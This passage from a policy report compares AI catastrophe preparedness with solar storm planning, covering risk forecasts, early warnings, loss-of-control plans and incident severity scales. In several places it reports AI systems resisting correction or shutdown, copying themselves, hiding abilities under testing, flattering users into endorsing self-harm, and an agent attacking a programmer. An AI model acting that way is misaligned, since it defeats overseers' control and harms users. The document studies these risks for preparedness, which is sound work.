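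### Misuse, accident and loss of control

How well storm planning transfers depends on the kind of catastrophe.

| Kind | How it begins | Can it adapt to defences? | Prospects for recovery | Fit with storm planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A system malfunctions or interacts badly with others | Usually not | Usually good | Close |
| Misuse | Someone uses AI to cause harm | Yes, through the attacker | Better for a cyberattack than for an engineered disease | Partial |
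| Loss of control | A system acts in ways that people cannot reliably correct or stop | Possibly | Uncertain, perhaps none | Weak, except in early stages |

An accident is the kind of AI catastrophe most like a solar storm. If software that balanced a power grid failed in unusual conditions, the result might resemble Malmö's blackout in 2003, when an oversensitive relay tripped during a solar storm. Nobody intended the harm, and engineers could trace the fault and correct it. Even if developers learned to make AI systems share human aims, Stix and colleagues expect that ordinary malfunctions would still sometimes occur, and that one of them could cause a loss of control if the system had enough access.

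A solar storm damages whichever transformers happen to be vulnerable, while someone misusing AI can search for the weakest one and attack when engineers are busy elsewhere. Storm exercises and recovery plans would still help after such an attack, but estimates based on how often past attacks succeeded would be less reliable, because attackers change their methods as defences and AI models improve.

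Loss of control is the AI risk least like a solar storm, because the AI system might resist correction while people tried to recover. The most useful lesson from storms is probably to decide in advance who may disconnect what. Transpower could switch off lines quickly during the May 2024 storm only because it had already chosen them.

### Closer comparisons: pandemics and nuclear power

Pandemics resemble AI misuse more closely than solar storms do. A disease spreads from place to place, evolves, and may be the weapon that an attacker uses AI to design. Chatham House cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths from Covid-19, yet finds that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international system for handling similar threats. It attributes this to weak institutions, disputes over the origin of the disease and low public trust. An AI catastrophe, unlike a solar storm, could easily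 produce similar disputes, with governments blaming one another's developers.

Nuclear power resembles AI more than a solar storm does in that people build reactors and profit from them, and a government can refuse to license a reactor or order it to shut down. Chatham House says the 1986 Chernobyl disaster forced countries to agree to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. It attributes the conventions' success partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed and gave governments a place to negotiate. However, a reactor is large, slow to build and easy for inspectors to find. Anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them, so shutting down one copy may leave others running elsewhere.

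## Can AI catastrophes be forecast, and how can governments prepare without a forecast?

No AI catastrophe is on record, so researchers have had to estimate the chance of one indirectly. They have surveyed experts, extrapolated from small tests of AI models, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps between a dangerous ability and harm. The resulting estimates are too uncertain to set a budget by, and some researchers argue that governments should plan without them.

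### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad.

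The panel put the average chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, it still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practice (95% interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
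| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The overall chance of a catastrophe depends on how these risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same disaster. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure, and they think the risks are probably correlated. The financial threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. At that level, an AI-driven rise of one fifth lasting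 a year would reach the threshold.

The intervals in the table show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, but the experts' individual answers varied far more. About 120 people were qualified to rate dangerous capabilities. If all of them answered, the width of that category's interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points among their answers. Many experts must have answered well below the average and some far above it. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts disagreed most about the severity of the worst outcomes, especially those with no historical base rate.

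The panel may also have overestimated the risk. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated the subjects they specialised in. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, but their threshold was around 800 million deaths, while the panel's was one million.

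Expert judgement works best when experts regularly find out whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback on AI catastrophes. Three rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings but may not correct an error that everyone shares. The answers also go out of date quickly. If the pace METR measured has continued, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown about tenfold since the last round.

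### From small tests to rare failures

A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that complies with a forbidden request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the problem, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred that trigger it.

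*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures before they occur. A language model's answers vary, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. The researchers measure each test query's chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. This distinguishes queries that are very unlikely to produce a harmful answer from those that come close to doing so, even if no failure occurs during testing.

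The riskiest queries follow a fairly regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Then, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−a)

The researchers estimate the constants C and a from the ten riskiest queries in the test. As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of working, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the left side by two thirds. Under the formula, one query in 100,000 has more than a 1.7% chance of working. A developer who had seen nothing worse than one in 10,000 would learn that some users will probably find a request that works about once in 60 attempts.

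The formula comes from extreme value theory, which storm researchers also use. It assumes an exponential tail on a transformed scale, so the developer has chosen the shape of the curve in advance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of tests, some starting from only 100 queries, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed scores, was too low more than twice as often. The researchers also forecast how models would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of about 5 percentage points, although a model's answers may not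 match its actions.

These tests extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method could extrapolate that far, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of query as the test contains, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's defences, although real attackers do.

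Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail even when extrapolating much less far. Using real prompts labeled toxic in a public data set, they forecast the highest chance, on any one prompt, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050.

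Their explanation is that the worst failures may come from a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100,000 is in an unusual style that a model handles badly, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none. The fitted line then describes only the other prompts, and better statistics cannot make up for the missing ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied extreme value theory to 7,725 queries, but all were variations on 309 originals, so the experiment could reveal little about new kinds of request.

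Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that its worst failures fall close to the line that a small test would predict. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold. The training uses a large set of inputs to stand in for real use, so it probably cannot help with kinds of input the developer did not think to include.

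Developers can also search for prompts that break a model. This finds more failures, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't show how often they would occur in normal use. The search can also miss worse behaviour, so the worst found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's tests missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so readily that it endorsed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

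### From capability to harm

Even a perfect forecast of a model's answers would not show how many people those answers would hurt. For that, researchers have to model what happens next. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes a simple formula:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(the misuse causes harm)

Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has occurred. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a much more detailed version for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimated these values without AI, then asked how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular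 tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so small improvements at each step can greatly increase its chance of success. If an attack has ten steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the success rate roughly triples, to about 35%. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the four main quantities could be twice or half its estimated value, the estimate of expected damage could be up to 16 times too high or too low.

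Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios they modeled, but they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate experts. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language model's.

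Anterola and colleagues used a similar structure to work out what safety thresholds developers should adopt. For cyberattacks, they based the total damage on published estimates but had to assume values for the individual routes to harm, and they describe those values as illustrations. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. That conclusion is more useful than a precise figure without evidence, because funders can see from it which evidence is missing.

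These models have little data to draw on outside the range of the benchmarks. Once an AI system can solve every task in a benchmark, its score stops rising even if its abilities keep improving. The models also cover only the routes to harm that their designers listed, and attackers may find others. The model of the US grid by Oughton, Bor and colleagues has a similarly weak input, its 75-ampere figure for transformer failure. A laboratory could improve that figure by overheating transformers, but no acceptable experiment would show how many people could carry out a biological attack with help from AI.

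### What could serve as an early warning?

Governments could manage with poor long-range forecasts if they could count on a warning shortly before an emergency. Grid operators get one when a CME reaches the spacecraft at L1. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a test for dangerous capabilities. Many developers have made if-then commitments, promising to apply specified safeguards once a model reaches a specified capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies built around capability thresholds by December 2025. Some of these policies, including Google DeepMind's, also provide for notifying the authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

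Companies can make if-then commitments without predicting when a model will become dangerous, but each commitment needs a clear trigger, and companies have chosen different ones. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it is likely to cause. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, having never set a threshold for it. The same model could therefore trigger a commitment at one company and not at another. A model that recognises a test and hides its abilities might not trigger a commitment at any company.

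The table lists other possible signals. The reporting deadlines come from Zhang and colleagues, while the remaining times are rough inferences.

| Signal | Who would see it first | Time before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's estimate of when its models will reach a new level of risk | The developer | Months, if the estimate is right |
| A test showing a dangerous capability | The developer or an outside tester | Weeks or months, if the developer delays release |
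| Suspicious requests to a released model | The developer | From days to none |
| An AI system copying itself onto other computers | The company that owns the computers | Perhaps none |
| A report of a serious incident | The government | None; harm may already have begun |

The first signal most resembles a NOAA watch. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to estimate when they might build models that exceed their highest existing risk tier, which could give officials time to prepare. Incident reports resemble alerts, which confirm that a storm is under way. The code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York will require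 reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports can help stop a second incident, but an attack as fast as WannaCry would spread around the world before most of the deadlines passed.

Monitoring a model during use could avoid some of the problems of testing in advance, because the data would come from actual users. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and forecasting how long a model can stay in service before the risk becomes too high. Monitoring would still miss an attacker who runs a copy of the model on private computers.

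Most of these signals start with developers, and somebody has to turn their reports into practical advice before they would be of much use to a hospital or a power company. China provided an example in early 2026, after an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete important data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry association told organisations to monitor it and shut down anything that behaved abnormally. The warning came after many people had installed the software, but it described a specific failure and led to specific instructions. American emergency managers found this kind of detail missing from solar storm alerts in 2024.

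Computer emergency teams are a sensible choice to issue AI warnings, at least for failures that affect software and networks. They would need developers to supply evidence quickly and health agencies to help with biological threats. Even then, some emergencies would give no usable notice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that some loss-of-control incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, which leaves only the safeguards already in place.

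### Planning without a forecast

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments rely too heavily on prediction. A typical risk register ranks threats by likelihood and impact, and officials then prepare for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had correctly predicted a pandemic, but they did not plan for a virus that spread through people without symptoms.

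The method works even less well for AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind Britain's register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. A disaster that might become possible in 2030 could therefore stay off the register until 2028, too late for protections that take as long to arrange as the American grid standard did.

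Their alternative is capability-based planning, which means preparing response abilities that serve many possible emergencies without first predicting which will occur. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can look for gaps in their preparations without knowing how likely this is, by asking who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the computers' owner switch them off.

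In the first of the method's three stages, planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. This is meant to avoid a lopsided list like the 15 national scenarios that American planners once used. Twelve of those involved terrorism, and the abilities the planners decided to build reflected that emphasis.

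Next, planners list the abilities a government might need and rate each one against each scenario. They ask whether the ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Finally, they apply a rule that reflects the government's priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, they count the scenarios in which an ability helps at least moderately without severe side effects. Under a stricter rule, they count only those in which it could change the course of the crisis.

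The pilot covered 13 of 65 abilities, and the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per ability. Nearly all 13 would need advance preparation. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under most of the rules. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start on coordination before settling arguments about how likely each threat is. The result did not hold under the strict rule, where mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other ability.

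The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five rules compared require the same minimum effectiveness score and so were likely to produce similar rankings. The fifth rule, which does not share that requirement, also shows that coordination helps in many crises but seldom ends one.

The pilot's most worrying result was that in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, so a gap in any of them could ruin the response. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28% of the time. A government that prepares for loss of control one ability at a time may therefore get little benefit until it has nearly all of them. By contrast, the New Zealand study found that even a partial set of blocking devices would prevent much of the loss from a solar storm.

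Capability-based planning still requires prediction, because someone has to choose the scenarios and guess whether an untried measure would work. Giving every scenario equal weight also means that a threat counts for more if it appears in more scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that their method cannot be used to set a budget or decide when to invest. Governments can use it to find missing legal powers and unclear responsibilities, which they can often fix cheaply whatever the probabilities are.

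### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Some researchers have drafted plans for a loss-of-control emergency. Gruetzemacher summarises two 2025 proposals from the research organisation RAND. Somani and colleagues emphasise organisational readiness and coordination between the many groups that would respond. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and outline the institutions it would need.

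Gruetzemacher's framework distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. An accident might begin when many automated systems interact too quickly for people to follow. The proposed remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic limit like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. If a system resists control, officials would instead take increasingly severe steps, checking after each whether the threat had passed. They would have to confirm that they had removed it before restoring normal service, or it could return.

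Circuit breakers are the more practical half of this plan. Companies can install them now, and stock exchanges and nuclear plants already use similar devices. But circuit breakers can also misfire, as the oversensitive relay in Malmö did. The case for the more severe steps is much weaker, because the framework leaves out detection and verification, and an official would hesitate to order a damaging shutdown without good evidence that it was needed. Gruetzemacher accepts that the most drastic measures could themselves cause catastrophic harm, so the plan also calls for stronger food, medicine and power supplies to help people survive them.

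China already includes AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, for monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues explain that China divides any emergency into four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI. Its guidelines advise companies to monitor their services continuously, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review their performance afterwards.

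With this approach, officials do not have to invent a chain of command during a crisis. However, China's existing AI rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and the guidelines are not binding. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey finding that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit to safeguards in advance. Britain's experience with solar storms is a reason for caution, since listing them on the national register did not ensure that departments had usable plans.

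### Which space weather habits carry over?

The easiest practice to copy is deciding in advance who is in charge. The American government had not fully done this before its 2024 solar storm exercise, and Mengesha and colleagues report a similar gap in Britain, where no named body is responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking what contacts officials already have with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. This costs little and would help even if every forecast were wrong.

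Rehearsals are also worth copying, but they should include private companies. Leaving them out, as the 2024 exercise did, would be a much bigger mistake for AI, because developers and cloud companies would probably see the problem first and control the systems that had to be switched off. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises for developers, cloud companies and government agencies, based on past incidents and near misses. An exercise could show whether a developer would share evidence that its lawyers wanted to withhold, and whether a cloud company would accept an official's authority to disconnect a customer. But the organisers would have to invent the behaviour of any AI system that resisted control, so they would not learn how a real one would behave.

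Britain could start with its National Capabilities Assessment, to which Mengesha and colleagues propose adding a set of AI scenarios. The 2026 assessment examined 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for weaknesses in the results. The AI scenarios would need frequent revision to avoid the mistake of American planners, who kept using their terrorism-heavy scenarios long after the threats had changed.

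Spending is easiest to defend when it helps in many different emergencies, as backup power does. A hospital with tested generators and a reserve of medicines would also cope better if the government shut down networks to contain an AI system, and officials who knew this would be less afraid to give the order. A government can justify much of that spending by the risk of storms and ordinary blackouts, without agreeing on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Measures that help only against AI, such as the power to disconnect a model from rented computers, need a separate argument. The cheap ones, mostly legal powers and agreed procedures, are worth having even if the experts' 10% should be 1%.

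## Would a severity scale for AI incidents help?

A government with the legal power to disconnect an AI model still has to decide when an incident is serious enough to justify doing so. Officials have a crude scale for solar storms, the G-scale. Several scales have been proposed for AI incidents, but there is no agreed one. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

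### Five levels of harm

The experts in the 2026 Delphi survey rated harm as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. This scale grew out of efforts to sort incidents that had already happened. Its main source is the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, which separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones, such as violations of rights. Researchers at MIT added numerical thresholds for their AI Incident Tracker, which rates each recorded incident for ten kinds of harm. In the survey, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to apply a scale of this type to harms that had not yet occurred.

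| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Dollars per casualty at the bottom of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | $1 million |
| 4, severe | From about 100 casualties to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | $1 million |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The last column divides the smallest financial loss at each level by the smallest number of casualties. If the two kinds of harm were equal at each level, one casualty would be as bad as losing $1 million at the bottom of level 4, but only $10,000 at the top. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule, which counts as level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The published financial thresholds also leave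 a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

### Adding persistence

In the *Loss of Control Playbook* of November 2025, Stix and colleagues use two measures instead of one. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it would be to stop the harm from continuing. They plotted 12 scenarios from the research literature on these two axes and divided them into three groups: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. Deviation, the mildest group, covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. These fall below the economic loss at which the US government treats an event as nationally significant.

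The second axis is useful because two incidents that do equal damage on the first day can need very different responses. If engineers have already shut down a faulty system, officials can concentrate on repairs, but if the system is still copying itself, they have to stop it first. The positions on the chart are only rough, and both axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so an event could look persistent just because it was expensive. They do not intend the boundaries between the groups to be exact.

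### When to involve other countries

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of when an AI incident needs an international response. Its method is a series of questions with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

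| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Continue (if no, discard) |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of system, such as military AI? | Discard |
| 3. Has AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have a dangerous model's files leaked without confirmed containment, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop a system? | Escalate immediately |
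| 4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together |
| 5. Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 or 5? | Escalate |
| 6. Does harm that has crossed borders, or is spreading, need international action? | Escalate |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate |
| 8. Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 and could happen elsewhere? | Alert |

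The third question does not require that anyone was harmed. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth covers harms that look minor individually. It groups incidents that share a technical cause and occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is 90 days for similar behaviour in different companies' models, because that takes longer to notice.

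Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, including a spying campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts, including one in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. They discarded the other three, including the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets. They rated that case level 5, the most severe in the set, but existing rules exclude military systems.

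The severity levels worked least well for psychological harm and sexual deepfakes. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, including some of children. Gomez and colleagues give two accounts of how their method caught this case. In one, the images reached level 4 when assessors counted them together. In the other, no single kind of harm got past level 3, and the case escalated only because it had crossed borders. The second account better fits their description of the severity test as "essentially non-functional" for this type of harm.

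Ten incidents are enough to reveal faults like this one but too few to show how often the method would raise false alarms. The people who designed the questions also answered them, so the test cannot show whether other assessors would reach the same results.

### Grading the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The tool's importance is disputed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's tool was the only new element and that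 the other steps needed no AI.

The theft is a level 4 on the Delphi study's scale because of its financial harm, and an event that kills half a million people is also a level 4. Someone who heard only that an AI incident had reached level 4 could not tell which of these had happened, whether the harm was still spreading, or whether anyone could undo it. Reporting a separate level for each kind of harm would distinguish the two events, but averaging those levels would obscure what had happened even more than a single level 4 does. If the theft rated 4 for financial harm and 1 for each of the tracker's other nine categories, its average would be 1.3, close to negligible.

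The grade also depends on how much of the loss to blame on AI.

| View of AI's role | Loss attributed to AI | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The theft could not have happened without the tool | $6.3 billion | 4 |
| AI accounts for a tenth of the loss | $630 million | 4 |
| AI accounts for a hundredth of the loss | $63 million | 3 |
| AI made no difference | None | Not an AI incident |

Level 4 is so wide that the grade stays the same unless AI's share is below about 1.6%. Whether the theft counts as an AI incident at all matters far more. The test used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Nobody can be confident of the answer for the Binance theft, because determined thieves might have found another way in.

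Gomez and colleagues avoid the need for a firm answer by asking only whether AI was part of the chain of causes and recording the assessor's confidence separately. On Binance's account, the hijacked tool was part of the chain, so the assessment would continue and lead to escalation at question 5. Segal's argument might lower the stated confidence but would not change the outcome. The rule is sensible in the first days of an emergency, when waiting for proof could be harmful. It suits statistics less well, since it would add the full $6.3 billion to the recorded cost of AI even if the tool had saved the thieves only a little time.

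Their own tests show how much can depend on this first question. They discarded an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If someone had confirmed that AI helped make the poison, the case would have escalated immediately. Under their own rule, an unclear AI role is a reason to keep a case open while investigators look for evidence, and they suggest that a "hold for investigation" category may be needed.

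### What could be measured before anyone is harmed?

Most of the experts who reviewed NOAA's storm scales wanted to keep grading the storm rather than the damage it causes. The AI scales grade damage, so they are of little use until some has occurred. An AI counterpart to the Kp index or the geoelectric field would have to measure the danger beforehand. No source proposes such a measure for AI, but there are a few candidates.

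The most obvious measure for a severity scale is a model's score on tests of dangerous abilities. But a model can deliberately score low if it detects that it is being tested. The score also doesn't account for what the model has access to, and the same model is far more dangerous when it can use a bank's payment system.

Another candidate is reach, meaning the number of systems an AI tool can get into and what it may do there. In January 2026, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 1.5 million access tokens, the digital keys that let software act on an account, and some of the agents could make payments. Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at level 2 or 3, because Moltbook closed the hole within hours, and the potential harm at level 4 or 5. Someone could count the tokens whether or not a thief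 used them. Binance could likewise have listed everything its AI tool was allowed to do before anyone hijacked it. In the terms used for storms, though, reach measures exposure, which is how much an AI system could damage, not how likely the system is to go wrong.

Speed of spread is closer to a measure of the hazard itself. Epidemiologists estimate how many people each patient infects, and an outbreak grows if the number is above one. Security companies measure breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first break-in and the first move into the wider network. Either measure could apply to an AI system that copies itself or to a malicious instruction that passes from one agent to the next. However, no one can measure the speed until a few cases have occurred, and some attacks leave no time to measure it. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that did more than $10 billion in damage, spread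 almost instantly.

A company could use reach to find its own weak points, much as a grid operator uses a map of the geoelectric field. Speed would be more useful to a national emergency team once an incident had begun. Neither measure could provide a single global number like the Kp index, but Kp is a poor guide to local effects.

### The top of the scale, and the number of levels

Level 5 has the same fault as G5. It covers everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction, a range of about 8,000 to one. Splitting it into tenfold steps would take only four levels, the last for more than a billion deaths. The extra levels would make little difference during an emergency, because a government would presumably do all it could in any of these cases. They would be more useful in forecasting, because experts who give a 10% chance of level 5 may be thinking of a terrible epidemic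 or of human extinction, which call for different precautions.

There is less evidence for fine distinctions lower on the scale. According to Gomez and colleagues, when MIT's researchers compared a language model's severity ratings with people's, the two disagreed 20% of the time. High ratings are also rare. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in MIT's tracker in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5. Even ten seems too many if level 5 means a loss of more than $100 billion, so the tracker probably uses lower thresholds than the Delphi study or applies them loosely.

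Other organisations use fewer levels. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed three: incident, serious incident and disaster. In 2018, international aid agencies replaced a three-level system for humanitarian crises with a single decision on whether to mobilise everyone. A similar yes-or-no decision would suit the first hours of an AI emergency, when little is certain. Investigators could assign one of five levels later.

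### Should a level trigger an action?

Grid operators and airlines act on storm levels, and question 5 in Gomez and colleagues' method works in a similar way. The nuclear industry has a seven-level accident scale, but it exists to inform the public. A government's duty to notify other countries depends instead on whether radiation could cross a border.

The nuclear approach seems better for AI. A developer that had to call in the authorities at level 4 would have a strong reason to argue for a 3, and the thresholds are vague enough to allow it. It is harder to argue about whether a model's files have leaked or whether the developer can still shut a system down, and these facts can be known sooner. They could trigger the emergency response, while the severity level would be used to tell the public how bad the incident was and to help researchers compare it with others.

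### Incidents that nobody counts

A scale can only grade incidents that someone reports. Public databases rely mainly on news stories and volunteers, so they miss harms that are gradual, private or outside the English-speaking press. Recorded cases of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, but Gomez and colleagues found no evidence that the problem had improved. Developers would often be the first to notice a problem, but they have little incentive to report it. Their own monitoring also has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

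The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The Moltbook exposure might therefore be a serious warning in one collection and a minor privacy breach in another. Sidhu and colleagues list other unsettled questions, such as when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. How repeated failures are counted can decide the grade. The Grok images could be thousands of incidents at level 2 or 3, or one at level 4 or 5.

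Some harms never become a distinct event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If this counts as an international incident, it is a continuous one. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating it as banks treat fraud, by measuring the usual rate and raising the alarm when it rises sharply. Developers currently use different definitions, so they would first have to agree on what to measure.

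Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template to make the records more complete and easier to compare. At first, these would help more than a better scale. Aviation offers a precedent, since its international rules define the purpose of an investigation as preventing accidents rather than assigning blame, which makes people more willing to report near misses. This approach would be harder to apply to AI developers that face lawsuits over the same events.

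### Can one scale rank different harms?

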